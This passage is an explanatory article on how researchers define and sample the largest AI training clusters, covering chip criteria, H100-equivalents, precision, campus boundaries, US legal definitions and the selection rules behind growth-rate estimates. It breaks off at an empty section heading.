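# How frontier AI training hardware is defined and sampled to estimate trends in compute and spending

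## Why do researchers track the largest AI clusters, and what do they measure?

An AI cluster is a group of specialized chips, connected by a fast network, that companies and research laboratories use to train and run artificial intelligence models. In March 2025 the largest known cluster was Colossus, built by the company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips, with hardware that cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. The leading cluster of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 28,000 chips and needed 13 megawatts.

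Nobody publishes a complete list of AI clusters, so researchers identify the ones they can from news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images, and fit a trend line to the largest. Forecasters use the growth rate to project how capable AI systems will become, how much electricity they will need and how much companies will spend on them. The rate depends heavily on which clusters are included. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, while the research institute Epoch AI found 3.3× a year for the largest single site since August 2024.

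### Chips, clusters and training runs

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. An AI chip, such as an NVIDIA H100 or a Google TPU, has circuits that carry out many of these multiplications at once and fast memory that supplies them with data. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and by late 2025 the top five designers had together delivered about 20 million AI chips.

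In a training run, a developer passes a large body of data through a model and, after each batch, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange their adjustments, so developers have usually kept the chips on one site. Inference, or running the finished model for users, puts less strain on the network between chips, and a company can spread it over many sites.

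The total arithmetic in a training run is its training compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The size of the cluster limits how much of it a developer can do:

training compute = peak operations per second × utilization × duration in seconds

Pilz and colleagues assume that chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical top speed in practice, a share called utilization. At that rate, Colossus, with a peak of about 2×10²⁰ operations per second, would perform about 6×10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

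Researchers track the largest AI clusters mainly to anticipate how much compute future models could be trained with. Models trained with more compute and more data have consistently performed better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models, those trained with the most compute at the time, has grown 5× a year since 2020. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and satellites can observe much of the construction, so the sites being built today give some idea of the training runs developers could attempt in the next few years.

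People who plan electricity grids or follow investment can use the data more directly. According to analyses in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Pilz and colleagues add that governments can use the data to compare the clusters on their territory with those in other countries.

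### Peak FLOP/s and precision

Researchers usually measure a cluster's performance by its peak FLOP/s, which is the maximum number of floating-point operations per second on the chip's data sheet multiplied by the number of chips. They use it because they can calculate it from a chip count, which is often all a company has disclosed.

Peak performance is a rough guide to useful work. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for other chips, and some lose more than others. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than NVIDIA's H100, yet SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. Pilz and colleagues cite this case to show how much depends on software. They also cite NVIDIA's H20, which has a seventh of the H100's peak but comes close to it on some inference work because its memory is fast.

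The same chip also has several peaks, one for each precision at which it can calculate. Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that the chip uses to store each value. An 8-bit value takes up half the space of a 16-bit value, so the chip can move and multiply twice as many in the same time. NVIDIA (2022) reports that 8-bit formats halve storage and double throughput on the H100 compared with 16-bit formats. But 8-bit values are also coarser. One of the H100's 8-bit formats keeps only three bits for the digits of a number, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only steps of an eighth. Developers have still found ways to train models well at lower precision. They moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and have since been moving to 8.

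Chip data sheets can overstate the speed available for training. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 in 8-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros that fall in a regular pattern. As far as outsiders can tell, frontier training runs mostly don't use it, so researchers halve the figures to about 989 at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Using 1,979 for 16-bit training would therefore overstate the chip's speed by a factor of two, although the same number is correct for 8-bit training.

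### H100-equivalents

Researchers often convert a cluster's performance into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance, because clusters contain many kinds of chip and numbers like 2×10²⁰ mean little to most readers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database calculates H100e by dividing a site's peak 8-bit performance, without sparsity, by 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100e by this method.

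The H100-equivalent (H100e) has no standard definition, and the choice of precision can substantially change the figure for older machines. Pilz and colleagues divide a cluster's 16-bit peak performance by the H100's 16-bit peak in their table of past record holders, which gives Summit 3,492 H100e. Elsewhere in the study, they take the cluster's highest peak at 32, 16 or 8 bits and divide it by the H100's 8-bit peak. Summit's V100 chips predate fast 8-bit arithmetic, so its highest peak is still the 16-bit one, and its figure drops to about 1,750 H100e. Colossus stays at about 200,000 either way, so it is 57 times as powerful as Summit under the first definition and about 115 times as powerful under the second.

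The choice of unit also affects comparisons between countries. The American clusters in the study total 850,000 H100e and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In FLOP/s, which the study normally gives at 16 bits, the totals are 9.1×10²⁰ and 1.9×10²⁰, a ratio of less than five to one. The most likely explanation is that fewer of the Chinese systems have chips with a fast 8-bit mode.

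### What the cost figures include

Hardware acquisition cost is the purchase price of a cluster's chips, servers and networking equipment. It excludes the building, electricity and staff. The $7 billion figure for Colossus is a hardware acquisition cost.

Other published figures cover less or more than the hardware acquisition cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts worldwide spending on chips alone at tens of billions of dollars a quarter, before networking and construction. Full capital cost covers the whole site. For each gigawatt of IT power (the power that the computing equipment can draw, without cooling), Epoch AI assumes $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Nearly a third of the capital cost is therefore outside the hardware acquisition cost. The cost of a training run also differs,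 because a run uses the hardware for only part of its working life and the developer must pay researchers too.

### How a growth rate comes out of the data

If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of performance or cost against time and look for a straight line:

log₁₀(y) = a + bt

Here y is a cluster's performance or cost, t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope. The fitting procedure, usually least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the distances are in logarithms, a cluster at twice the trend counts as much as one at half the trend.

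If the slope of the line is b, the annual growth factor is 10ᵇ. With a slope of 0.4, a line at 100,000 H100e (a logarithm of 5) rises to about 250,000 H100e (a logarithm of 5.4) a year later. The doubling time in years is log(2) / log(growth factor), which is 0.301 / 0.398 = 0.76 years, or about nine months, for growth of 2.5× a year, and 0.301 / 0.519 = 0.58 years, or about seven months, for 3.3×.

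| Growth factor | Slope b | Doubling time | Multiple after five years | What grows at this rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 0.28 | 13 months | 25 | Hardware cost of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 98 | Performance of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| 3.3× | 0.52 | 7 months | 391 | Capacity of the largest site, from August 2024 | Epoch AI |
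| 5× | 0.70 | 5 months | 3,125 | Training compute of frontier language models, from 2020 | Epoch AI |

From the same starting point, a trend that doubles every seven months is about four times as high after five years as one that doubles every nine months. Researchers usually report a confidence interval with the growth factor. The standard interval reflects how widely the points scatter around the trend line, but it doesn't account for clusters missing from the data.

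### Populations and samples

Statisticians have terms for describing that problem. Suppose a historian wants to know how fast a country's buildings have been getting taller. The population is all the country's buildings. She cannot visit them all, so she works from newspaper reports of openings, and the buildings in those reports are her sampling frame. Her selection rule is to keep each building that ranked among the ten tallest in her files on the day it opened. Her coverage is the share of the country's total floor space inside the buildings she has recorded.

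Her line will describe skyscrapers, and she will learn almost nothing about houses from it. If the newspapers never reported on military buildings, it will describe only the skyscrapers they did report on. Low coverage of buildings overall need not make the line inaccurate, since she could miss every house in the country and still measure skyscrapers correctly.

Pilz and colleagues used a similar method. They found 389 reasonably certain clusters that began operating between 2019 and March 2025, and fitted their trends to the 57 that ranked in the top ten when they started operating. They estimated that their dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that its own database covered 26 percent, by dividing the 5.2 million H100 equivalents it had located by the end of March 2026 by the 20.2 million sold through 2025, allowing three months for installation. By 3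 December 2026, its estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

A coverage figure makes sense only with a population attached, and three of them are easy to confuse.

The total stock of **all AI chips** includes hardware regardless of how its owners use it. Epoch AI estimates it from the revenue and shipments of five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and counts chips on delivery, so the total includes some not yet installed in a data center. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Pilz and colleagues coincidentally found the same growth rate for leading clusters, but their figure describes individual machines over an earlier period, so neither result confirms the other.

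Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Which is the largest depends on the measure. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts but more efficient chips, which give it the most computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) compared with New Carlisle's 0.8 million. These figures are uncertain even for a site as well known as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard instead lists at 1.5 million H100e.

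A large training run may use part of a site or span several, as Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly did. Much frontier hardware is not used for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly equally between research and development and inference. The research half includes experiments as well as final training runs. The same source estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. The largest single site in the world then had about 470,000.

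### Who produces the data

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI or from people who have worked with it. Researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote the 2025 study. Epoch AI took over the study's dataset and renamed it "GPU clusters" because many of the machines in it do work unrelated to AI. Epoch AI now marks it as deprecated and sends readers to its database of AI data centers.

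The TOP500 has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, but it relies on owners to submit their machines. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia sell databases and trackers. Pilz and colleagues note that these firms usually keep their sources and methods private, so outsiders can do little to check public estimates against the firms' data.

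## What counts as one AI supercomputer?

To rank clusters or fit a trend to them, researchers must first decide which machines to include and where each one ends. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a computer system on one contiguous campus that can support training large AI models. Owners rarely publish enough for an outsider to tell whether a system can do that, so the study relies on which chips the system contains and how fast they could run in theory, which are easier to find out.

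### Which chips qualify

NVIDIA's V100, A100, H100 and GB200 qualify, as do Google's TPUs and the other processors in an existing catalogue of machine learning hardware. Pilz and colleagues require a chip outside the catalogue to meet four conditions. It must support a number format common in AI training, such as 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integers. It must have circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, like the tensor cores in NVIDIA's processors. It must have high-bandwidth memory or something similarly fast. Finally, it must have been used to train a model in a public database of notable AI models, so an uncatalogued chip cannot qualify until that use is publicly known.

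Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count the processors in Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer with about 108,000 of them, as AI chips. The processors work mainly as general-purpose CPUs, and few details about the machine are public. They included OceanLight because its processors support 16-bit arithmetic and it ranked among the ten most powerful machines of its time. The second reason is somewhat circular, since OceanLight has a rank among AI supercomputers only if its processors count as AI chips.

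The decision matters because OceanLight is the record holder for June 2021 in the study's table, with 1.7 times the 16-bit performance of Summit, the previous leader. OceanLight leads because it has many more processors. Each provides about 55 teraFLOPS (the machine's peak divided by its processor count), less than half the 125 teraFLOPS of each of Summit's V100s. Including OceanLight therefore makes the leading machine's chip count jump from 28,000 to 108,000 in 2021, then fall to 38,000 in 2022, when Frontier at Oak Ridge takes the lead.

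A system with suitable chips must also have at least 1 percent of the performance of whichever system leads when it starts operating. Pilz and colleagues measure this using the system's highest peak performance at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision. They set aside 85 entries that were too small and another 14 for other reasons, including unsuitable chips.

### Where one system ends

Pilz and colleagues considered drawing the boundary of an AI supercomputer around a building, a campus, everything within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or any group of chips that can train a large model together, however far apart they are.

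Counting each building as a separate supercomputer would split systems that work as one. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had two buildings in operation on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that together they held 254,674 H100e. A dataset that counted by building would list two systems of about 127,000 H100e each, even if a fast network connected them.

A fixed distance limit avoids that problem, but Pilz and colleagues did not know the precise location of most of their systems. The choice of limit could also change which system ranks as the largest. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 280,000 and 560,000 H100e in April 2026. A limit wide enough to include both would have made them one system of 840,000 H100e, more than the 690,000 at New Carlisle, the largest single site at the time.

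Researchers would ideally count any group of chips that can train a large model together as one supercomputer. That requires knowing how the chips at each site are connected and how much data can pass between sites, but Pilz and colleagues found that public reports almost never include these details. They settled on treating each campus as one supercomputer, because a campus includes neighboring buildings and outsiders can often identify it.

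Owners' descriptions are not much help. Data Center Map, a commercial directory, notes in *About our Data* that one operator may market a campus of four buildings as a single data center while another markets each building separately.

Researchers sometimes cannot confirm even that a system is on a single campus. Pilz and colleagues marked 20 entries as unclear, because the system might span several campuses, and 8 as probably not a single cluster. They excluded both groups from their trends. Elsewhere in the study they say they excluded 36 entries on these grounds, and they don't explain the difference. They had already removed other entries by that stage, so the figure should if anything be lower than 28.

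Either way, this is less than 5 percent of the 825 entries in the full dataset, but some of the systems in doubt are large. Pilz and colleagues left out 30,000 H20 chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably owns, because they could not tell whether the chips were in one place. They also left out clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 without specifying that each was on one campus. A confirmed cluster of that size would have been bigger than Frontier, which led the study's list in June 2023 with 14,566 H100e.

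The authors had particular trouble confirming the boundaries of company systems and Chinese systems. Some Chinese computing zones, for example, publish one total for several campuses. A strict campus rule therefore removes more from some parts of the industry than from others.

### Peak speed and training ability

The tests for chips and performance do not cover the network between the chips, although training depends on it. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the Azure cloud business, explains that the chips must exchange their results before they can update the model, so a single slow link leaves all the others idle. Two clusters with identical chips can therefore have the same peak FLOP/s but take very different times to train the same model.

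Pilz and colleagues include clusters with inadequate networks, arguing that an owner can upgrade the network for about 10 to 20 percent of the system's total cost. For Colossus, with $7 billion of hardware, that would be $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. Peak performance is therefore best read as what an owner could achieve after some further spending. This measure seems reasonable for estimating a country's capacity over several years, but it is less helpful for working out which machine could have trained a particular model on a particular date.

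Software can widen the gap between peak and actual performance, as it did for AMD's MI300X. Pilz and colleagues expect this to matter most for clusters built on Chinese chips, which lack an equivalent of CUDA, the mature software platform for running work on NVIDIA's processors. If those clusters achieve a smaller share of their peak, comparing clusters by peak FLOP/s overstates their capability.

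Peak FLOP/s can understate how well a chip performs at inference. When a language model writes a reply, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or piece of a word, and they often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. The fast memory of NVIDIA's H20 therefore makes up for much of its low peak. Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing systems by FLOP/s for training and by memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, for inference.

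Despite these faults, low-precision peak performance is a better guide to AI training than LINPACK, the traditional benchmark that the TOP500 list uses to rank supercomputers. LINPACK times a machine as it solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle reaches 5.6×10¹⁷ FLOP/s on LINPACK and Japan's Fugaku reaches 4.4×10¹⁷, so Eagle is about 27 percent faster. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak is 2.9×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, almost seven times Fugaku's 4.3×10¹⁸. Eagle is equivalent to about 14,700 H100s and Fugaku to about 2,200.

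Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for fast low-precision arithmetic, so it gains little speed from using lower precision. The LINPACK results come from actual runs and the 8-bit figures from data sheets, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. A researcher who relied on LINPACK would treat the two machines as nearly equal for AI work.

### From supercomputers to clusters to data centers

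When Epoch AI changed its term from "AI supercomputers" to "GPU clusters", it also stopped claiming that every entry could work as a single system. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a GPU cluster as a large group of AI chips on one continuous campus, which its owners only "sometimes" configure as an AI supercomputer, with high-bandwidth networking between the chips. The tests for chips and performance stayed essentially the same, so the new name did not in itself add or remove machines.

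The move from GPU clusters to "AI data centers" changed what counts as one entry. In the GPU cluster dataset, Epoch AI creates a new entry when a cluster's performance rises by more than 20 percent or when its owner replaces most of the chips. The original Colossus had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 280,000 in July 2025, which would make three entries under the 20 percent rule. In the data center database, the site has one entry with a series of dated estimates. The database's 96 sites have 576 such estimates, an average of six each.

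Whether researchers count clusters or sites affects the data used to estimate a trend. A campus that expands in stages can supply several points, each with its own starting date, to a trend based on clusters. In a database of sites, the researcher has to choose which of the campus's dated estimates to use.

An AI data center can also be more than one machine. Epoch AI counts the capacity of all the AI chips it estimates are on a site, whether or not they work together. For example, it lists three users for Colossus 2, which are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. They could be running separate work on what a ranking lists as one enormous computer. The figure shows how much AI hardware is in one place, which may be much more than any one user can apply to a training run.

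The newer database doesn't settle the question of boundaries either. Meta's Prometheus has several sites in and around New Albany, Ohio, but a single entry, which held the single-site record for parts of 2026. The Stargate project has a separate entry for each location. Abilene has two entries: one for the Stargate site, where Oracle owns the chips, and one for an expansion where Microsoft is the owner. For 17 of the 96 sites, Epoch AI records the wider project they belong to, so users could add some of them together, but the headline rankings list them separately.

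The range of sites in the database has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database began with 13 large American sites that had a total of about 2.5 million H100e, an average of roughly 190,000 each. It has since added much smaller sites, such as a campus in Sines, Portugal, with an estimated 32,000 H100e in April 2026, and its title no longer includes "frontier". Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make coverage more even across countries. With few exceptions, it leaves out sites that began operating before 2024. Estimating a trend from 2019 to the present therefore requires joining two datasets that count different things.

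### Training across several campuses

A campus boundary works best if developers train each model on one campus. Google and OpenAI had reportedly gone beyond that with Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was building for it. The company had just opened a data center near Atlanta, the second of a design that it calls Fairwater, and connected it to the first in Wisconsin. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

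Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, writes in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Each of Microsoft's Fairwater data centers runs one cluster on a single network, with connections of 800 gigabits per second between chips. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year to build a separate network that joins the sites to one another and to its older supercomputers.

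Distance between sites delays communication. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 meters of fiber and at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles, roughly 11,000 times as long. Microsoft's engineers put the racks on two floors to shorten the cables inside each building. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, this leaves the long-distance link as the main remaining source of delay. Developers can reduce the effect of the delay by having each site do more work between exchanges, but they cannot eliminate the delay itself.

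Not all training work needs such close coordination. Microsoft points out that training now includes the initial pass through a large body of text, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves through trial and error) and the generation of synthetic data. A developer could do the initial training in one state and generate synthetic data in another, with relatively little traffic between the two sites. Both sites would then have contributed to the same model without working as one supercomputer.

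Microsoft's announcement is better evidence of the company's plans than of what it had done. A Microsoft manager described Fairwater as a network of sites supporting one job, but neither of the company's accounts names a model trained that way. Epoch AI puts the Wisconsin site's AI capacity at zero as late as 28 January 2026, more than two months after the announcement, and at about 450,000 H100e by 16 April. In June, WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that Microsoft had finished its first data center there. Large-scale training across the two Fairwater sites is very unlikely to have started before 2026.

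*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also pursuing "scale-across" networking to connect sites in different regions.

If researchers had counted the Fairwater pair as one system, it would have taken the record in April 2026. Atlanta had about 370,000 H100e, and together with Wisconsin it had 820,000, compared with 690,000 at New Carlisle. The pair would still have been ahead in late May, when Prometheus reached 760,000. But it's hard to say which sites such a system should include. Microsoft's network also connects to older supercomputers, and if those include its Goodyear and Project Osmium sites, the total rises to nearly 1.2 million H100e.

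Pilz and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their dataset does not record whether a developer used several supercomputers for one training run, and they would need to know the bandwidth between supercomputers to judge which ones could work together. They suggest that as training spreads across sites, analysts may have to measure the total capacity each company controls instead of individual machines. That total would be easier to define, but it would include a lot of hardware the company uses for other purposes.

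### Legal definitions

Governments face the same questions when they want owners to report their clusters. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order covered machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

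That threshold is ambiguous because the order specified neither the number of bits nor whether to assume sparsity. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 50,500 at 8 bits, or 25,300 at 8 bits with sparsity. The largest cluster that Pilz and colleagues list for June 2024, one of Meta's, had 24,576 H100s, just short of even the lowest of these counts. When Colossus reached about 100,000 H100s that September, it had about twice the required performance at 8 bits but was about 1 percent below the threshold at 16 bits.

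The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that month. Under the rule, owners would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. The department would have kept the reports confidential, so they would not have improved the public estimates.

The proposed definition differed from the order's in several ways. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the department raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the new text excluded sparsity. It also omitted the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so linked sites could arguably have counted as one cluster if a long-distance connection like Microsoft's qualified as the "data center networking" in the definition.

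President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. No federal reporting rule for AI clusters appears to have replaced it. Two other federal definitions cover related things:

| Definition | Minimum size | Network | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supercomputer" in US export regulations, added October 2022 | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 64 bits, or 2×10¹⁷ at 32 bits | None | Within 41,600 cubic feet |
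| Cluster in Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 100 Gbit/s | Single data center |
| Cluster in the proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity | Over 300 Gbit/s | Not specified |
| "Data Center Project" in the federal permitting order, July 2025 | Over 100 megawatts of new load for AI | None | One facility |

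The export regulations control sales of chips and equipment for foreign supercomputers. They set the boundary of a supercomputer by physical volume, an option that Pilz and colleagues did not consider. The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* is meant to speed up construction. It covers facilities for inference as well as training and measures them by electrical load. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Abilene in March 2026, the order's 100-megawatt threshold would supply about 88,000 H100e, and that number will rise as chips become more efficient, even if the threshold stays the same.

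## How is a cluster judged to be at the frontier on a given date?

By March 2025, a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify for the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. Summit, the leading cluster of 2019, had about 1,750 H100e, so an exact copy that opened in March 2025 would have been too small to include.

The frontier consists of the largest clusters in operation. Because it moves quickly, researchers compare each cluster with the others that existed on the day it opened. They don't update the ranking later, so a cluster that opened as the second largest keeps that rank in the data even after larger ones open.

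### Three selection rules

To apply any of the rules, a researcher sorts all known clusters by opening date and works through them in order. For each one, she looks up the largest cluster in existence that day (which may be the new one) and counts how many existing clusters are larger than the new one. She then applies one of three tests:

- Under the 1% rule, she keeps the cluster if it has at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest.
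- Under the top-10 rule, she keeps it if no more than nine existing clusters are larger.
- Under the record rule, she keeps it only if it is larger than every existing cluster.

Pilz and colleagues use the 1% rule to decide what enters their dataset and the top-10 rule to choose the clusters for their trend lines. Between these steps, they remove entries that fail their definition, along with 92 possible duplicates, 15 entries whose existence is too uncertain and 113 that were only planned. They treat an entry as a possible duplicate if they think it has more than a 25 percent chance of repeating another, so some of the entries they remove are probably distinct clusters.

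Fifty-seven clusters reached the top ten over 74 months, or about one every six weeks. Epoch AI uses the record rule for its trend in the largest single site.

All three rules compare a cluster with the largest *known* clusters. If a company revealed next year that it had opened an enormous cluster in 2022, researchers would have to re-rank the clusters that opened after it, and some would drop out of the sample.

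### An invented example

Suppose eight clusters open over four and a half years. Because there are so few, this example uses a top-2 rule instead of the top-10 rule.

| Cluster | Opening (years from start) | Size (thousand H100e) | Share of the largest at opening | Rank at opening | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 100% | 1 | Record, top-2, 1% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 40% | 2 | Top-2, 1% |
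| C | 1 | 6 | 60% | 2 | Top-2, 1% |
| D | 2 | 25 | 100% | 1 | Record, top-2, 1% |
| H | 2.5 | 2 | 8% | 5 | 1% |
| E | 3 | 20 | 80% | 2 | Top-2, 1% |
| F | 4 | 100 | 100% | 1 | Record, top-2, 1% |
| G | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 8 | None |

A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the sizes gives an annual growth factor of 1.78 under the record rule, 1.93 under the top-2 rule, 1.69 under the 1% rule and 1.02 with no rule.

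The record holders grow from 10,000 H100e to 100,000 in four years, which is a factor of 1.78 per year (the fourth root of ten). D opens halfway between A and F, so its size moves the line up or down without changing the slope, and the growth rate depends only on A and F. If F had only 60,000 H100e, the growth factor would have been 1.57 per year.

The top-2 rule adds B, C and E, which are all well below the record line. B and C lower the early part of the line more than E lowers the later part, so the line becomes steeper and the growth factor rises to 1.93. Most of the increase is due to B, since without it the factor would be 1.79, almost the same as under the record rule.

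The 1% rule also keeps H, which is small and opens in the second half of the period. Including H lowers the later part of the line and reduces the factor to 1.69.

G has only 800 H100e when F has 100,000, so it fails all three tests. If the researcher includes it anyway and leaves the other seven clusters unchanged, the factor falls to 1.02, which means a doubling every 34 years instead of every 16 months. G has this much effect because least squares gives each cluster the same weight regardless of its size, and a point at the very end of the period, like G, has the most leverage on the slope.

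### Why the list must start before the trend

B ranks second with only 40 percent of A's performance because no other cluster is on the list. Suppose another cluster, with 8,000 H100e, had opened before year 0. It would be too early to count in the trend, but it would push B and C to third place and out of the sample. The top-2 growth factor would fall from 1.93 to 1.64.

Pilz and colleagues had the same problem with clusters that opened in early 2019. With no earlier clusters on their list, the first ten to open that year would all have ranked in the top ten, however small they were. They therefore collected data on 225 older systems, which they used to work out the ranks but left out of the fitted lines. Summit, which opened in 2018, affects the trend only by influencing which later clusters rank in the top ten.

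Pilz and colleagues searched less thoroughly for older systems, using about 80 percent fewer search terms for January 2016 to January 2019 than in their main search. They still found several clusters from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend. They could not tell whether these were the largest in the world until 2021 or whether their dataset was missing larger ones. They left the older systems out of the fit because they considered the data too limited, though they think including them would probably have lowered the growth rate for the number of chips.

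### Fixed thresholds before 2017 and after 2024

The 1% threshold rises with the leading cluster during the study period and is fixed before and after it. For clusters that opened before 2017, Epoch AI requires at least 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at any precision, roughly 1% of the largest pre-2017 cluster's performance. Six H100s exceed this at 8-bit precision. For clusters that opened after 2024, the minimum is 1,000 H100e, or 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024.

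A fixed threshold becomes looser as clusters grow. When Colossus doubled to 200,000 H100e in February 2025, the 1,000 H100e minimum fell to 0.5% of the largest cluster's size. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100e. The minimum was then less than 0.07% of that size, and a 1% rule would have required about 14,750 H100e. A database with a fixed threshold therefore includes more small clusters toward the end of the period. These affect a fitted line in the same way as G, unless the researcher applies a stricter rule before fitting it.

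Before 2017, the threshold errs in the other direction. It equals about 1 percent of the performance of the largest cluster in the whole period, so a machine that opened years earlier, when the leading cluster was much smaller, needed more than 1 percent of that leader's performance to qualify.

The study and the later documentation also use different thresholds for early 2025. Pilz and colleagues kept raising the threshold until March, when it reached about 2,000 H100e, whereas the documentation fixes it at 1,000 from the start of the year. A cluster of 1,500 H100e that opened that March would qualify under the documentation but not under the study. This doesn't affect the top ten clusters, which are far larger.

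A site in the United States generally needs about 100 megawatts of IT power at full buildout to be included in Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centers, according to the organization's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the 2,263 megawatts planned for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest in the ranking by planned capacity. Because the threshold applies to a site's eventual size, a site can be in the database before it has any working chips. Under the record rule, such a site doesn't count until its chips are running.

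### Which precision decides the rank

For the 1% rule, Pilz and colleagues use a cluster's highest peak performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits. For the top ten, they use only 16-bit performance.

Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance for the trends because chips with a fast 8-bit mode were sold before developers commonly trained models with it. Ranking clusters by their highest peak speed would have credited those from the early 2020s with speed that their owners were probably not using for training. Extrapolating that trend would also have assumed that developers will keep moving to lower precision, which Pilz and colleagues did not want to predict. They don't know exactly when 8-bit training became common, because developers seldom report the precision they use.

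The paper gives no separate reason for using the highest peak in the 1% rule. One advantage is that it includes more systems, since 96 percent of the clusters have a figure for the highest peak and 92 percent have one for 16 bits. But it sets a higher bar for older chips. When Colossus had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, a new cluster built from V100s, which have no fast 8-bit mode, would have needed about 15,800 of them to reach 1 percent of Colossus's highest peak, but only 7,900 to reach 1 percent of its 16-bit peak.

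The choice of performance measure can determine which cluster holds the record. Frontier leads the study's list for June 2022 at 16 bits. Epoch AI ranks it second by highest peak performance on its opening date, with 92 percent of the performance of the Microsoft cluster associated with GPT-4. Frontier's chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the Microsoft cluster's evidently are. A record rule would therefore include Frontier only at 16 bits, while a top-10 rule includes it under both measures.

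The top ten is less sensitive to the choice. Ranking by the highest peak gives 59 clusters instead of 57 and changes the growth factor for performance from 2.54 to 2.55. The ranks in Epoch AI's published cluster dataset use the highest peak, so selecting the top ten with that column gives a slightly different sample from the one behind the study's main result.

### When did it open?

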